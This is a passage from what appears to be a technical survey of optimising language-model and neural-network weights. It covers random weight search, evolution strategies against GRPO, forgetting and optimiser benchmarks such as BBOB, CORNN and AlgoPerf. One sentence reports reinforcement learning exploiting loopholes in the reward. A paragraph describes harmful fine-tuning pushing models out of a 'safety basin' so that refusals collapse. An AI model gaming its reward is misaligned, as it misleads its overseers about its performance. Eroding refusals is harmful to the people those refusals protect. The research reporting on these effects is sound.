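On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, a search of 200 trials found a single model that solved 67.8% of the test problems. The original model solved 61.5%, and the best of 1,000 randomly changed copies solved 66.1%. On MATH-500, the search raised the score used for selection, but the resulting model did worse than the original on new problems.

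Across all 200 candidates from one run, scores on the selection set and on new questions rose together until the selection score reached about 80%. Beyond that, the selection score climbed to 88% while the score on new questions stayed flat. The top candidates were mostly lucky on the selection questions, so a better search selected more for luck. Enlarging the selection set from 200 to 1,000 questions improved the final models.

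In one run, Cendra's group found a changed version of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 that solved 34.5% of new Countdown problems by itself, against 15.5% for the original. This is the clearest example of a real single expert. Later runs didn't find the region containing it again, even within the same 64 directions, so such experts can't have been dense there.

Zhang and colleagues looked for structure shared by many good changes. In 25 pairs of model and task, they split the top 50 random changes into two halves and compared the main directions of variation in each. The halves overlapped more than random sets of directions would in all 25 pairs, but their average changes agreed in only 10. The overlap challenges the argument that good changes have nothing in common, because any two random directions in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, whether or not they are good. But unevenness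 in the noise itself could also make the halves overlap. Their method, CoRP, combines 500 changes into one update, giving more weight to those that agree. It beat the single best change from RandOpt by 6.5 points on average, with a tenth as many guesses.

Deciding between the two explanations requires a test without voting. Researchers could draw thousands of weight changes and equally many logit biases, pick the single best of each on one large set of questions, and score both on a second set with a checker that accepts answers in any format. The best weight change should clearly beat both the best bias and the original model if nearby experts explain the gains, but not if diversity and voting do. The test should include models with at least 32 billion weights, since Gan and Isola found the highest density there and Dufour's language experiments stopped at 7 billion.

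### Evolution strategies on every weight

RandOpt keeps only its best guesses, while an evolution strategy combines all its guesses into an update and repeats. Before 2025, researchers had applied evolution strategies to networks with up to a few million weights, often with populations of 10,000 or more guesses. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to update every weight in language models of up to 8 billion weights, with a population of only 30. They rescaled the scores within each population to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also made each model always pick its most likely token, so that all differences in score came from the weights.

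Qiu's group found that the evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO on Countdown with all seven models they tested. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 it reached 60.5%, compared with 20.1% for PPO and at most 32.5% for GRPO. With the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 it reached 61.2%, compared with 42.8% for PPO and 51.3% for GRPO. The group tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used a single setting for the evolution strategy. They also found that reinforcement learning tended to exploit loopholes in the reward unless they added an extra penalty, while the evolution strategy did not. They attribute this to the evolution strategy optimising the average score of a population of models, which is harder to exploit than the score of one model.

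The size of the advantage depends on how well the reinforcement learning works. For the same Llama model and task, Gan and Isola report 10.0% for GRPO, a fifth of what Qiu's group obtained. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned both methods on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and found them about equal:

| Task | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
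|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

A population of 30 is puzzling, because the formula given earlier for a population's gradient estimate implies a cosine of only about 0.00009 with the true gradient. Each update is about 8.7 long, but the part along the gradient is at most about 0.00075. The rest is random movement. Hoy and colleagues show that if almost all of the movement is random, its squared length after T steps should be

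α²dT/N,

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights and N the population size. With their settings, this predicts lengths of 86.6, 122.5, 150.0 and 173.2 after training on one, two, three and four tasks in turn. They measured 87.3, 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 to 1.8.

An evolution strategy works here because random changes to the weights do little damage, while a small but consistent drift improves the task score. This fits the finding in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension.

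Researchers disagree about how small the population can be. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports that fine-tuning has worked with a population of one when the reward is the cross-entropy, but has often needed about 30 when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. The paper attributes much of the gap to standardising the scores. With two members, standardising turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a lead of one correct answer produces as large an update as a lead of fifty. Without standardising, fine-tuning with a population of two improved the GSM8K results of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

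Right-or-wrong scores also produce ties, which give no information about which member is better. If two members each have an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly, they tie on it 82% of the time. Larger batches of questions make ties rarer.

To get more from each evaluation, Kaya and Hashemi modified EGGROLL to evaluate each random direction once instead of in a mirrored pair. In 14 tests with equal running time, on models with up to 14 billion weights, the change significantly improved results in 11 and significantly worsened none. Two studies examine coverage, the range of problems a model can solve when it has several attempts, which can matter more than its first answer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports broader coverage with evolution strategies than with GRPO, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also describes evolution strategies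 as a way to improve coverage.

### How far the weights can move

Random changes to the weights can make a model forget. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the four tasks in turn and tested its general knowledge after each. With the evolution strategy, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Running the evolution strategy for 300 steps per task instead of 100 made the model forget earlier tasks badly. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports substantial forgetting in smaller models too, and attributes it to updates that are larger and spread over more weights.

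These figures give a rough size for the region in which the model keeps its skills. Moving the weights a distance of 173, or about 0.0027 per weight across 4 billion weights, lowered the MMLU score by less than 4 points. Along GRPO's direction, a distance of only 1 raised Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 75%, and moving further quickly lowered it. The model's general abilities also declined faster along GRPO's direction than along the evolution strategy's, which behaved much like a random one. Although the two solutions were at different distances from the starting weights, the straight line between them had no barrier, as expected for two models that start from the same trained weights.

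In 2024 ShengYun Peng and colleagues found a similar region for safety behaviour, meaning a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. They moved the weights of several open models along random directions. The models stayed about as safe as before close to the original weights, but safety collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance. They called the inner region the safety basin, and described harmful fine-tuning as moving a model out of it.

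In 2025, Huanran Chen and colleagues found basins for general ability, mathematics, coding and safety that got wider as models grew. Larger models therefore tolerate more noise in their weights, which supports the suspicion that this tolerance explains part of the rise in solution density. However, the landscape was steep in the worst directions at every model size, and fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights nearly along those directions.

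Random and worst-case directions can differ so much because a random direction shows only the average curvature, as in the plots of random planes. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and only 1,000 directions, all equally curved, affect its refusals. On average, a random step then does one seven-millionth of the damage of an equally long step in one of those directions. It would have to be about 2,600 times as long to do equal damage.

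*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if fine-tuning on an unrelated task moved the weights in a random direction, the chance of a large overlap with a small set of safety-critical directions would be exponentially small, and safety would survive. Experiments with real fine-tuning systematically contradicted this prediction, because a gradient isn't a random direction even when the task has nothing to do with safety. The width of a safety basin therefore shows how much noise a model can withstand, for example from rounding its weights, but not how much fine-tuning.

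## Benchmarks for gradient-free optimisers

The trials in the last two sections used different tasks, budgets and settings, so their results don't give a ranking of the methods. A benchmark suite fixes these choices in advance. Each optimiser gets the same problems and the same number of function evaluations, and runs many times from different random starts. Researchers then compare the best values found, or the number of evaluations needed to come within a set distance of the optimum.

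### Synthetic test functions

Most benchmark suites for gradient-free optimisers consist of formulas with a known optimum. The two most popular are BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), which runs on the COCO software platform, and the suites from the competitions at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) traces the practice back to at least the 1970s. Many of the functions still in use, such as Rastrigin's rippled bowl and Rosenbrock's curved valley, date from the 1980s or earlier.

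BBOB has 24 noise-free functions in five groups, each focused on certain difficulties (*A Collection of Deep Learning-based Feature-Free Approaches*, 2022). Every function works with any number of variables and has many instances, created by transformations that keep its overall shape, such as shifts and rotations. The instances guard against lucky successes. For example, an optimiser that pulls all its candidates towards zero does very well on a bowl centred on zero, but not on a shifted one.

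The benchmark problems have far fewer variables than even a small neural network such as LeNet-5, which has about 60,000 weights. Zarzecki and Arabas put the limit at 40 variables for the standard COCO suites and 100 for the standard CEC suites. The large-scale versions reach 640 for COCO and 1,000 for CEC, while a CEC suite of real-world problems stops at 30.

### What a ranking on these functions means

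In *Benchmarking that Matters*, Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025) argue that people use benchmark suites such as BBOB for purposes their designers never intended. BBOB's designers chose each function to reveal something about how an algorithm behaves. For instance, the suite includes a round bowl and a bowl whose steepest direction is a million times as curved as its flattest. Comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows how well it copes with bad conditioning. But nobody chose the functions as a fair sample of the problems people need to solve, so averaging results over all 24 is not a reliable way to find a winner.

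The "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that every search algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible functions. A benchmark ranking therefore holds only for problems that resemble those in the suite.

In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, Ono, Harada and Miura (2026) had a language model write formulas in five variables and kept those that best separated a genetic algorithm from differential evolution. Some searches looked for formulas that favoured the genetic algorithm and others for formulas that favoured differential evolution. In both cases, the intended winner was ahead in more than 80% of trials. A random search was enough to favour differential evolution. In all ten attempts, it found a formula on which every run of differential evolution beat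 every run of the genetic algorithm, although sometimes by a tiny margin, such as a best value of 0.3227 against 0.3228.

BBOB may also be a poor way to tell good optimisers apart. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) reports a large mismatch between the difficulty of BBOB's functions and the ability of current algorithms. If every algorithm solves a function, or none does, the function doesn't help rank them.

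The loss landscape of a tanh network has a huge number of equivalent best points, large flat regions and no natural boundaries, and it usually has far more than 1,000 variables. Synthetic suites mostly lack these features. Their conditioning may be fairly realistic, though, since the curvatures that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model also cover about six orders of magnitude. There is also some direct evidence that optimiser rankings change on network weights. In the control tasks of El Saliby and colleagues, simple evolutionary algorithms were competitive with methods that beat them on standard test functions.

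### CORNN: 324 small regression networks

Malan and Cleghorn (2021), in *A Continuous Optimisation Benchmark Suite from Neural Network Regression*, built a suite from network training itself. It is called CORNN, and each of its problems is to fit a network to a known function of two inputs:

1. Take one of 54 functions and compute its value at 5,000 random points. Use 75% of the points for training and the rest for testing.
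2. Scale the inputs to run from −1 to 1 and the outputs from 0 to 1.
3. Choose one of six networks, with one, three or five hidden layers of ten units and either tanh or ReLU units. They have 41, 261 or 481 weights.
4. Minimise the mean squared error on the training points, then measure it on the test points.

Pairing each of the 54 functions with each of the six networks gives 324 problems. Users of the suite don't need to understand neural networks, because the software takes a list of weights and returns the network's error.

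Malan and Cleghorn compared CMA-ES, differential evolution, particle swarm optimisation and pure random search. Each had 5,000 function evaluations per problem, where one evaluation is a full pass through the training data, and ran 30 times. In every pairing of two methods on a problem, a statistically significant win earned three points and a draw earned one. All three population methods beat random search. These were the leaders at the end of the budget:

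| Hidden layers | Weights | Tanh units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | CMA-ES | particle swarm |
| 3 | 261 | differential evolution | particle swarm |
| 5 | 481 | differential evolution | particle swarm |

The fixed budget may explain why the 41-weight tanh network was the only tanh network on which CMA-ES led, because CMA-ES needs many more evaluations to learn the shape of a larger landscape. But size can't be the whole explanation, because particle swarms also won on the 41-weight ReLU network. On the ReLU networks, CMA-ES was the fastest to find fairly good solutions, but it settled on worse final solutions than the swarm did.

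A function can be easy or hard for a network to fit for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to minimise. All the methods except random search reached almost zero error on Easom's function, which is practically flat apart from one narrow dip. A search for the minimum can easily miss the dip, but a network can fit the function almost perfectly by giving the same output everywhere. The hardest function to fit was a wavy one called Periodic, with typical errors of about 0.25. Since the targets lie between 0 and 1, always outputting their average would give an error of at most 0.25, so these runs had learned practically nothing.

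### Adam on the same problems

Unlike synthetic suites for black-box search, CORNN makes it easy to run gradient methods on the same problems. Malan and Cleghorn ran Adam with its default settings for 5,000 steps and compared it with the best of three population methods on each function. On the one-layer tanh network, the best population method had a lower median error than Adam on only about seven of the 54 functions, and by a small margin. Adam's lead was greater on the five-layer tanh network. On the five-layer ReLU network, the best population method had the lower median error on about nine functions.

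This comparison favours the population methods in two ways. They get three attempts at each function, and Malan and Cleghorn picked the best after seeing the results. Adam also had to use all 3,750 training examples for every step. With batches of 50, the same number of passes through the data would have allowed 375,000 steps instead of 5,000. Gradient-free methods can use batches too, but the noise makes it harder for them to tell which candidates are better. The comparison favours Adam in one way, because a gradient takes somewhat more computation than a single evaluation of the loss. Malan and Cleghorn did not tune any of the methods, and they present the results as a demonstration of the suite rather than a contest.

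The task is hard without gradients on this budget. Even on a perfectly round bowl with 481 weights, the simple random search described earlier would use most of the 5,000 evaluations to cut the loss a hundredfold.

CORNN's landscapes are probably harder to optimise than those of large networks. Its layers have ten units and its training sets have 3,750 examples, so its networks are far narrower than the widths at which spurious minima become rare or harmless. Zero error may also be unattainable, a problem that Gallagher's 2001 teacher–student proposal avoids.

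### NeuroEvoBench: thousands of weights

Lange, Tang and Tian (2023), in *NeuroEvoBench*, argue that deep learning researchers have little practical guidance on evolutionary methods, partly because the existing benchmarks test the wrong problems. Their suite has 11 tasks. Two are conventional, namely BBOB itself and a set of models that imitate the tuning of small machine-learning systems. The other nine require a search over network weights:

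| Task | Weights | Population | Generations | Evaluations per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers in a sequence | 3,425 | 128 | 5,000 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,994 | 128 | 2,500 | 80 |
| Ant (simulated robot) | 4,136 | 512 | 2,000 | 248 |
| Fetch (simulated robot) | 4,650 | 512 | 2,000 | 220 |
| MNIST, read as a sequence | 10,090 | 512 | 3,000 | 152 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 11,274 | 128 | 4,000 | 45 |
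| Breakout (simplified Atari game) | 51,923 | 256 | 1,500 | 7 |
| Asterix (simplified Atari game) | 51,989 | 256 | 1,500 | 7 |
| Generating MNIST images | 52,984 | 256 | 10,000 | 48 |

The ten optimisers are four genetic algorithms and six evolution strategies, which include the method of Salimans and colleagues and separable CMA-ES. Full CMA-ES, whose covariance matrix would have 1.4 billion distinct entries on the largest task, is not included. One evolution strategy and one genetic algorithm have learned update rules, which their designers evolved on a small set of test problems.

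Lange and colleagues tuned every method equally, trying 50 random settings of each on each task and drawing the last ten from a narrower range around the best so far. They then reran the best setting with five random seeds. Most methods came close to their best within 20 trials. On Asterix and Breakout, however, scores fell substantially in the reruns, so the tuning had partly selected lucky runs. The search for expert language models near pretrained weights had the same problem.

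Evolution strategies generally beat the genetic algorithms, but none was best on every task. The learned methods led on some tasks, such as the two simulated robots, but didn't generalise well to tasks unlike those they had evolved on. The advantage of evolution strategies fits the earlier result on the simulated humanoid, where Such's genetic algorithm was far slower than the evolution strategy.

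Lange and colleagues also compared these results with those on BBOB and the tuning problems, and concluded that small synthetic benchmarks aren't enough to predict how well a method will perform on network weights. Their comparison is the most direct evidence that rankings don't carry over, although it comes from one set of ten methods.

Further tests used only the method of Salimans and colleagues. Larger populations always gave better results for the same number of generations, but they also used more evaluations. With noise added to the Ant task's rewards, using extra evaluations to test more candidates always worked better than using them to score each candidate several times. Larger networks didn't always help. The suite includes no gradient-based method, so it can rank evolutionary methods against one another but can't show when to prefer them to Adam or a policy gradient method.

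Newer suites focus on whether a method can transfer what it has learned. MetaBox's *Neuroevolution* problem set combines 11 robot-control tasks with six network shapes, from no hidden layers to five, giving 66 problems of at least 1,000 weights each. For optimisers that learn their own update rules, the easy version has deep networks in the training set and shallow ones in the test set, and the difficult version reverses this. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025) uses two benchmarks in which tasks become more complex step by step. In one, networks imitate logic circuits, and in the other, simulated robots encounter walls and obstacles. Evolutionary methods varied in how well they transferred skills, but often beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

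### Small networks as shared test cases

Some researchers prefer problems small enough to study in detail. For a 2019 workshop, Kerschke, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *The Machine Learning and Data Analysis (MLDA) Problem Set, v1.0*, proposed five kinds of problem, including clustering, finding the highest point on a map of the Earth, and placing buoys that generate energy from waves. One is a network with one input, three tanh units and one output:

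f(x) = v₀ + v₁ tanh(w₀₁ + w₁₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₀₂ + w₁₂x) + v₃ tanh(w₀₃ + w₁₃x).

The network has ten weights, and the loss is the mean squared error over 50 evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1. There are four versions, with target functions x², sin x, |x|, and a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

The step version shows why even a tiny network makes an awkward benchmark. With v₀ = v₁ = ½, w₁₁ = w and all other weights zero, the network outputs ½ + ½ tanh(wx), which gets closer to a step as w grows. The loss falls from about 0.00001 at w = 100 to about 0.000000003 at w = 200 and keeps falling towards zero, but no finite weights reach it. The problem therefore has no optimum from which to measure an optimiser's distance, and any bounds on the weights determine the best possible score.

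IJCNN's 2023 *Competition on Reproducibility and Loss Landscape Mapping in Feed-forward Neural Networks* put understanding ahead of winning. It invited researchers to reproduce an old experiment, map the loss landscape of one training problem, or do both. Mapping meant collecting many points where training stops, much as Gallagher, Downs and Wood had done in 1998, instead of looking for a single best one. *Using Individual Problem Instances for Exploratory Black Box Optimisation Benchmarking* (Gallagher, 2025) uses XOR networks as a case study.

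### Attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Zarzecki and Arabas propose such attacks as test problems with very many variables. Each colour value of each pixel is a variable, giving 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image. Each variable may change by at most ε. The optimiser has access only to the classifier's output probabilities. The objective rewards making the correct class unlikely and penalises large changes with strength α.

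Zarzecki and Arabas first tested whether the problem has many local optima. They used a simple local search that raised randomly chosen pixel values until the label changed, then reduced each change as far as possible. Over 1,000 runs per image, it ended at solutions of differing quality, which they take as evidence of many local optima. But this search can end at different points even on a landscape with only one optimum. Suppose the label changes as soon as two pixel changes add up to 1. One run may stop at (0.4, 0.6) and another at (0.7, 0.3), because shrinking either pixel's change alone would restore the old label. The only smallest change is (0.5, 0.5), and a search that adjusts both pixels at once can move straight to it.

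The comparison covered seven methods with default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, success rates ranged from 53% to 97%, with the highest from a genetic algorithm, so the test does separate the methods. With α = 0, however, every successful attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded at the first step, because the random noise in the starting population had already changed the label. Later iterations produced no more successes. The comparison needs pure random search as a baseline, as in CORNN.

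These problems are much larger than the synthetic suites, but unlike in training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and the search is over its input. The input space has natural boundaries and no interchangeable hidden units, so a good result there is weak evidence that an optimiser will be good at finding weights.

### Exploratory landscape analysis

Exploratory landscape analysis (ELA) describes a problem by a list of numbers computed from a sample of points. Olaf Mersmann and colleagues introduced it in 2011. Gjorgjieva, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *On the Structural (Dis)agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization*, use a typical version:

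1. Spread 50 points per variable evenly over a box, so 500 points for ten variables.
2. Compute the function's value at each point.
3. Compute 62 features from the points and their values. They cover such things as the distribution of the values, smoothness, ruggedness and how well a simple formula fits.

One feature of a problem is the share of the variation in its objective values that a quadratic formula explains. For g(x) = x², that share is 100%, while a straight line explains none of the variation over a box centred on zero. Several such features together make each problem a point in a feature space, so researchers can see which problems are close together.

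Malan and Muñoz (2025), in *Why We Should be Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms on Neural Network Training Tasks*, used ELA to compare a suite of training tasks with BBOB and found that the two occupy different regions of the feature space. They describe the training tasks as having weak global structure, several global optima and large neutral areas. They argue that benchmark suites should include such tasks so that researchers can develop evolutionary algorithms for cases where following the gradient may not be the best approach.

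The finding supports the critics of synthetic suites, but ELA features depend heavily on the sampling method, as Quentin Renau and colleagues showed in 2020. They also depend on the box from which the samples are drawn. Over the range from −5 to 5, a quadratic explains about 52% of the variation in Rastrigin's function in one variable. From −30 to 30 it explains more than 99.9%, because the ripples are tiny compared with the height of the bowl. Network weights have no natural box, and Bosman's experiments showed that ruggedness, neutrality and searchability all change with its size. Part of the distance between training tasks and BBOB could therefore reflect the choice of box.

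Some features also change when the problem stays the same for the optimiser. For example, multiplying the loss by ten makes a fitted line ten times as steep but doesn't affect differential evolution or particle swarms, which only check which of two losses is lower. Gjorgjieva and colleagues cite work showing that shifting, scaling or rotating a function can also change its features.

The usual sample of 50d points also becomes too small as the number of variables, d, grows. A full quadratic has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, which exceeds 50d from 97 variables upwards. For the 481-weight networks in CORNN, the quadratic would have 116,403 coefficients and the sample only 24,050 points. Tanabe (2021), in *Towards Exploratory Landscape Analysis for Large-scale Optimization*, proposes reducing the number of dimensions first, and *Does Dimensionality Reduction via Random Projections Preserve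 Landscape Features?* (2026) examines one way of doing so. However, the discarded variables may still affect the loss. On a perfectly round bowl in 481 variables, a quadratic in any two of them explains only 0.4% of the variation, so even this easy landscape would look like noise.

### Choosing an algorithm from features

The main practical use of ELA is algorithm selection. Researchers compute the features of many benchmark problems, record which optimiser does best on each, and train a model to predict the best optimiser for a new problem. The model is worth using only if it beats the "single best solver", the optimiser with the best average result, which needs no features.

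How well these models do depends on how they are tested. Most studies train on BBOB and test on shifted or rotated versions of the same 24 functions. Kononova and colleagues say this may be too easy, since a couple of features can be enough for almost perfect selection. Holding out whole functions is much harder, and *A Collection of Deep Learning-based Feature-Free Approaches* avoided it because some properties appear in so few BBOB functions that a model can't learn them from the rest. Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues, in *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, found that predictions tend to carry over to another suite when the two suites have statistically similar features. A 2025 study cited by Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that no feature-based selector beat the single best solver on problems unlike the training set.

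ELA's features may not capture what affects an optimiser's performance. Gjorgjieva and colleagues blended pairs of BBOB functions into 8,280 problems with ten variables, then grouped them separately by ELA and by each of three newer descriptions that neural networks learn from samples. ELA produced 6 groups, and the others produced 5, 12 and 355. They then checked whether problems in the same group had the same best variant of differential evolution or of particle swarm optimisation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between groups and best variants was at most 0.063 for any of the four descriptions.

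One response is to add more varied training problems. *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (2024) draws them from blended BBOB functions and finds that the best selection method depends on the test problems. *Improving Automated Algorithm Selection by Advancing Fitness Landscape Analysis* (2023) uses neural networks to create new problems. The method picks a combination of features that no existing problem has, then fits a network whose output, as a function of its inputs, has those features. When tested on BBOB functions, it reproduced several but made an inadequate copy of one. In the resulting problems, optimisers search over the network's inputs, as in the adversarial attacks.

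For network weights, these results are a reason not to rely on a selector trained on BBOB. Selectors transfer to similar suites, and Malan and Muñoz found that network-training tasks aren't similar to BBOB. Nobody appears to have built a selector for network training. In CORNN, the leading population method depended on the activation function and the number of layers, both known from the network's design, so a simple selector might use them and need no sampling.

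## Benchmarks for gradient-based optimisers

Benchmarks for gradient-free methods give every method the same number of function evaluations. That budget doesn't suit gradient-based optimisers, because one step of some methods takes twice as long as one step of others. Gradient-based optimisers also have settings, especially the learning rate, and a good method with bad settings often loses to an ordinary one with good settings. A ranking therefore depends on how much tuning each method gets and whether progress is measured in time or steps, as well as on the choice of tasks.

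### Benchmarking rules since the 1990s

New training algorithms used to be tested on few realistic problems, if any. *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking* (Prechelt, 1995) reported on 113 articles that presented a new algorithm. Of these, 34% tested it on no realistic problem, 41% on one, and only 6% on more than two.

Prechelt set four requirements for benchmarking. Volume means using at least two realistic problems from different fields. Validity means not adjusting settings on the test data, and not inventing problems whose structure matches the solutions the algorithm produces. Reproducibility means publishing every setting and the exact data. Comparability means using the same data, encoding and split as other researchers, so that results can be compared directly. To make this easier, he released Proben1, a collection of 45 data sets for 15 problems, already divided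 into training, validation and test parts.

These rules don't specify how much tuning each method should get. In 2021 Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig compared fifteen popular optimisers in more than 50,000 training runs. The best optimiser changed from task to task, and newer methods didn't consistently beat Adam. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) cite these results in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* as evidence that unequal tuning can account for most of the speed-ups claimed for new optimisers.

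Wen and colleagues found the same problem in language-model research. Several papers had compared a new optimiser with AdamW using the settings published for GPT-3. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made training a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the new methods claimed. Copying settings from one optimiser to another doesn't solve the problem either, because the best settings can differ. Lion, which moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

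### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) proposed AlgoPerf, a benchmark that treats tuning as part of the algorithm. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs it. Each task fixes the network, the data, the loss, the hardware, a target score on validation data and a time limit. Entrants can change only the weight updates, the batch size and how batches are chosen. AlgoPerf scores an algorithm by how long it takes to reach the target.

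The first competition had eight tasks, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer, recognising speech with two different networks, predicting the properties of molecules, and translating between languages. Time limits ranged from about 2 to 21.5 hours.

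There are two tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants supply one range of settings for all tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it, run them, and keep the fastest time. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and take the median of the fastest times. Under self-tuning, entrants supply one configuration for all tasks, or an algorithm that tunes itself during the timed run. Self-tuning entries get a longer time limit but no parallel trials.

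An entry's score is the average of the points it earns on each task. For each task, let r be the entry's time to reach the target divided by the fastest entry's time. The entry earns (4 − r)/3 points if r is at most 4, and none if it is slower or misses the target. An entry that is fastest on every task scores 1.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams and took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. It multiplies the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices, whereas Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. It trained about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned baseline that used NAdamW, a version of AdamW with a form of momentum that looks one step ahead. Schedule-Free AdamW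 won under self-tuning and trained about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline.

No entry reached every target, and five entries were each the fastest on at least one task. Distributed Shampoo won because it was reliable, although it was fastest on only two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the best entry on translation. Only one entry trained the ResNet-50 reliably within the time limit. It was also the only one whose range of settings included SGD with momentum, which may partly explain its success, since SGD often does about as well as AdamW on image networks.

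Average speed-up is a poor substitute for the score because it treats a missed target as if the entry had reached it just after the time limit. One entry ranked third by average speed-up despite getting a valid result on only four of the eight tasks.

Time to a target also depends on the quality of the software. While preparing the competition, the organisers found gaps of up to 60% between versions of the same task in JAX and PyTorch, the two frameworks that entrants could use. They reduced most of these gaps to about 12% or less.

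### The 2026 standings

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, give the latest results for self-tuning. The new version adds a ninth task, training a language model on web text, and uses newer hardware. These are some of the 13 entries:

| Rank | Entry | Score | Targets reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 6 |
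| 2 | AdEMAMix with settings that make it AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.519 | 6 |
| 4 | NAdamW, the earlier baseline (JAX) | 0.451 | 5 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 |
| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 4 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 3 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 0.246 | 3 |

Most optimisers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the length of training has to be set in advance. Schedule-Free AdamW instead keeps the learning rate high and evaluates the model at a running average of the weights. If a weight bounces between −1 and 1 across a valley, its average is close to 0, even though no single step lands there. The winning version still missed the targets for the language model and both image networks, and no entry reached the ResNet-50 target.

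The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW and phases it in gradually. This entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the slow average never had much effect and the entry was, by accident, effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

Muon was the fastest entry on two tasks, advertisements and molecules, and took at most 1.4 times as long as the fastest entry on two more. Its score is low because it missed the other five targets. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon rose to first place. But easing all targets by the same percentage doesn't ease all tasks equally. With targets 10% easier, the old baseline reached the advertising target in about 5% of its original time and the language target in about 75%.

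The next experiment ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks to test how well settings carry over between tasks. The speed for a task is the time limit divided by the time needed, which was extrapolated if a run stopped short. The table compares the average speed when each task uses its own best setting with the average speed when all tasks share the best single setting. DiLoCo runs AdamW for 50 to 150 steps and then treats the total movement of the weights as one large gradient.

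| Optimiser | Best setting for each task | One setting for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |

Muon is the best of the four when tuned for each task, but NAdamW is slightly better without per-task tuning. The shares depend on the ranges searched, though. The search varied DiLoCo's learning rate by a factor of about 3 and Muon's by a factor of 1,000, so a random setting for Muon was more likely to be bad.

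### How Muon works

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so that the weights move about as far in weak directions as in strong ones:

1. Keep a running average M of the gradient matrix G, by M ← βM + (1 − β)G.
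2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Call the result X.
3. Replace X by aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, use the usual constants a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. Rescale the result so that its entries have a standard size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

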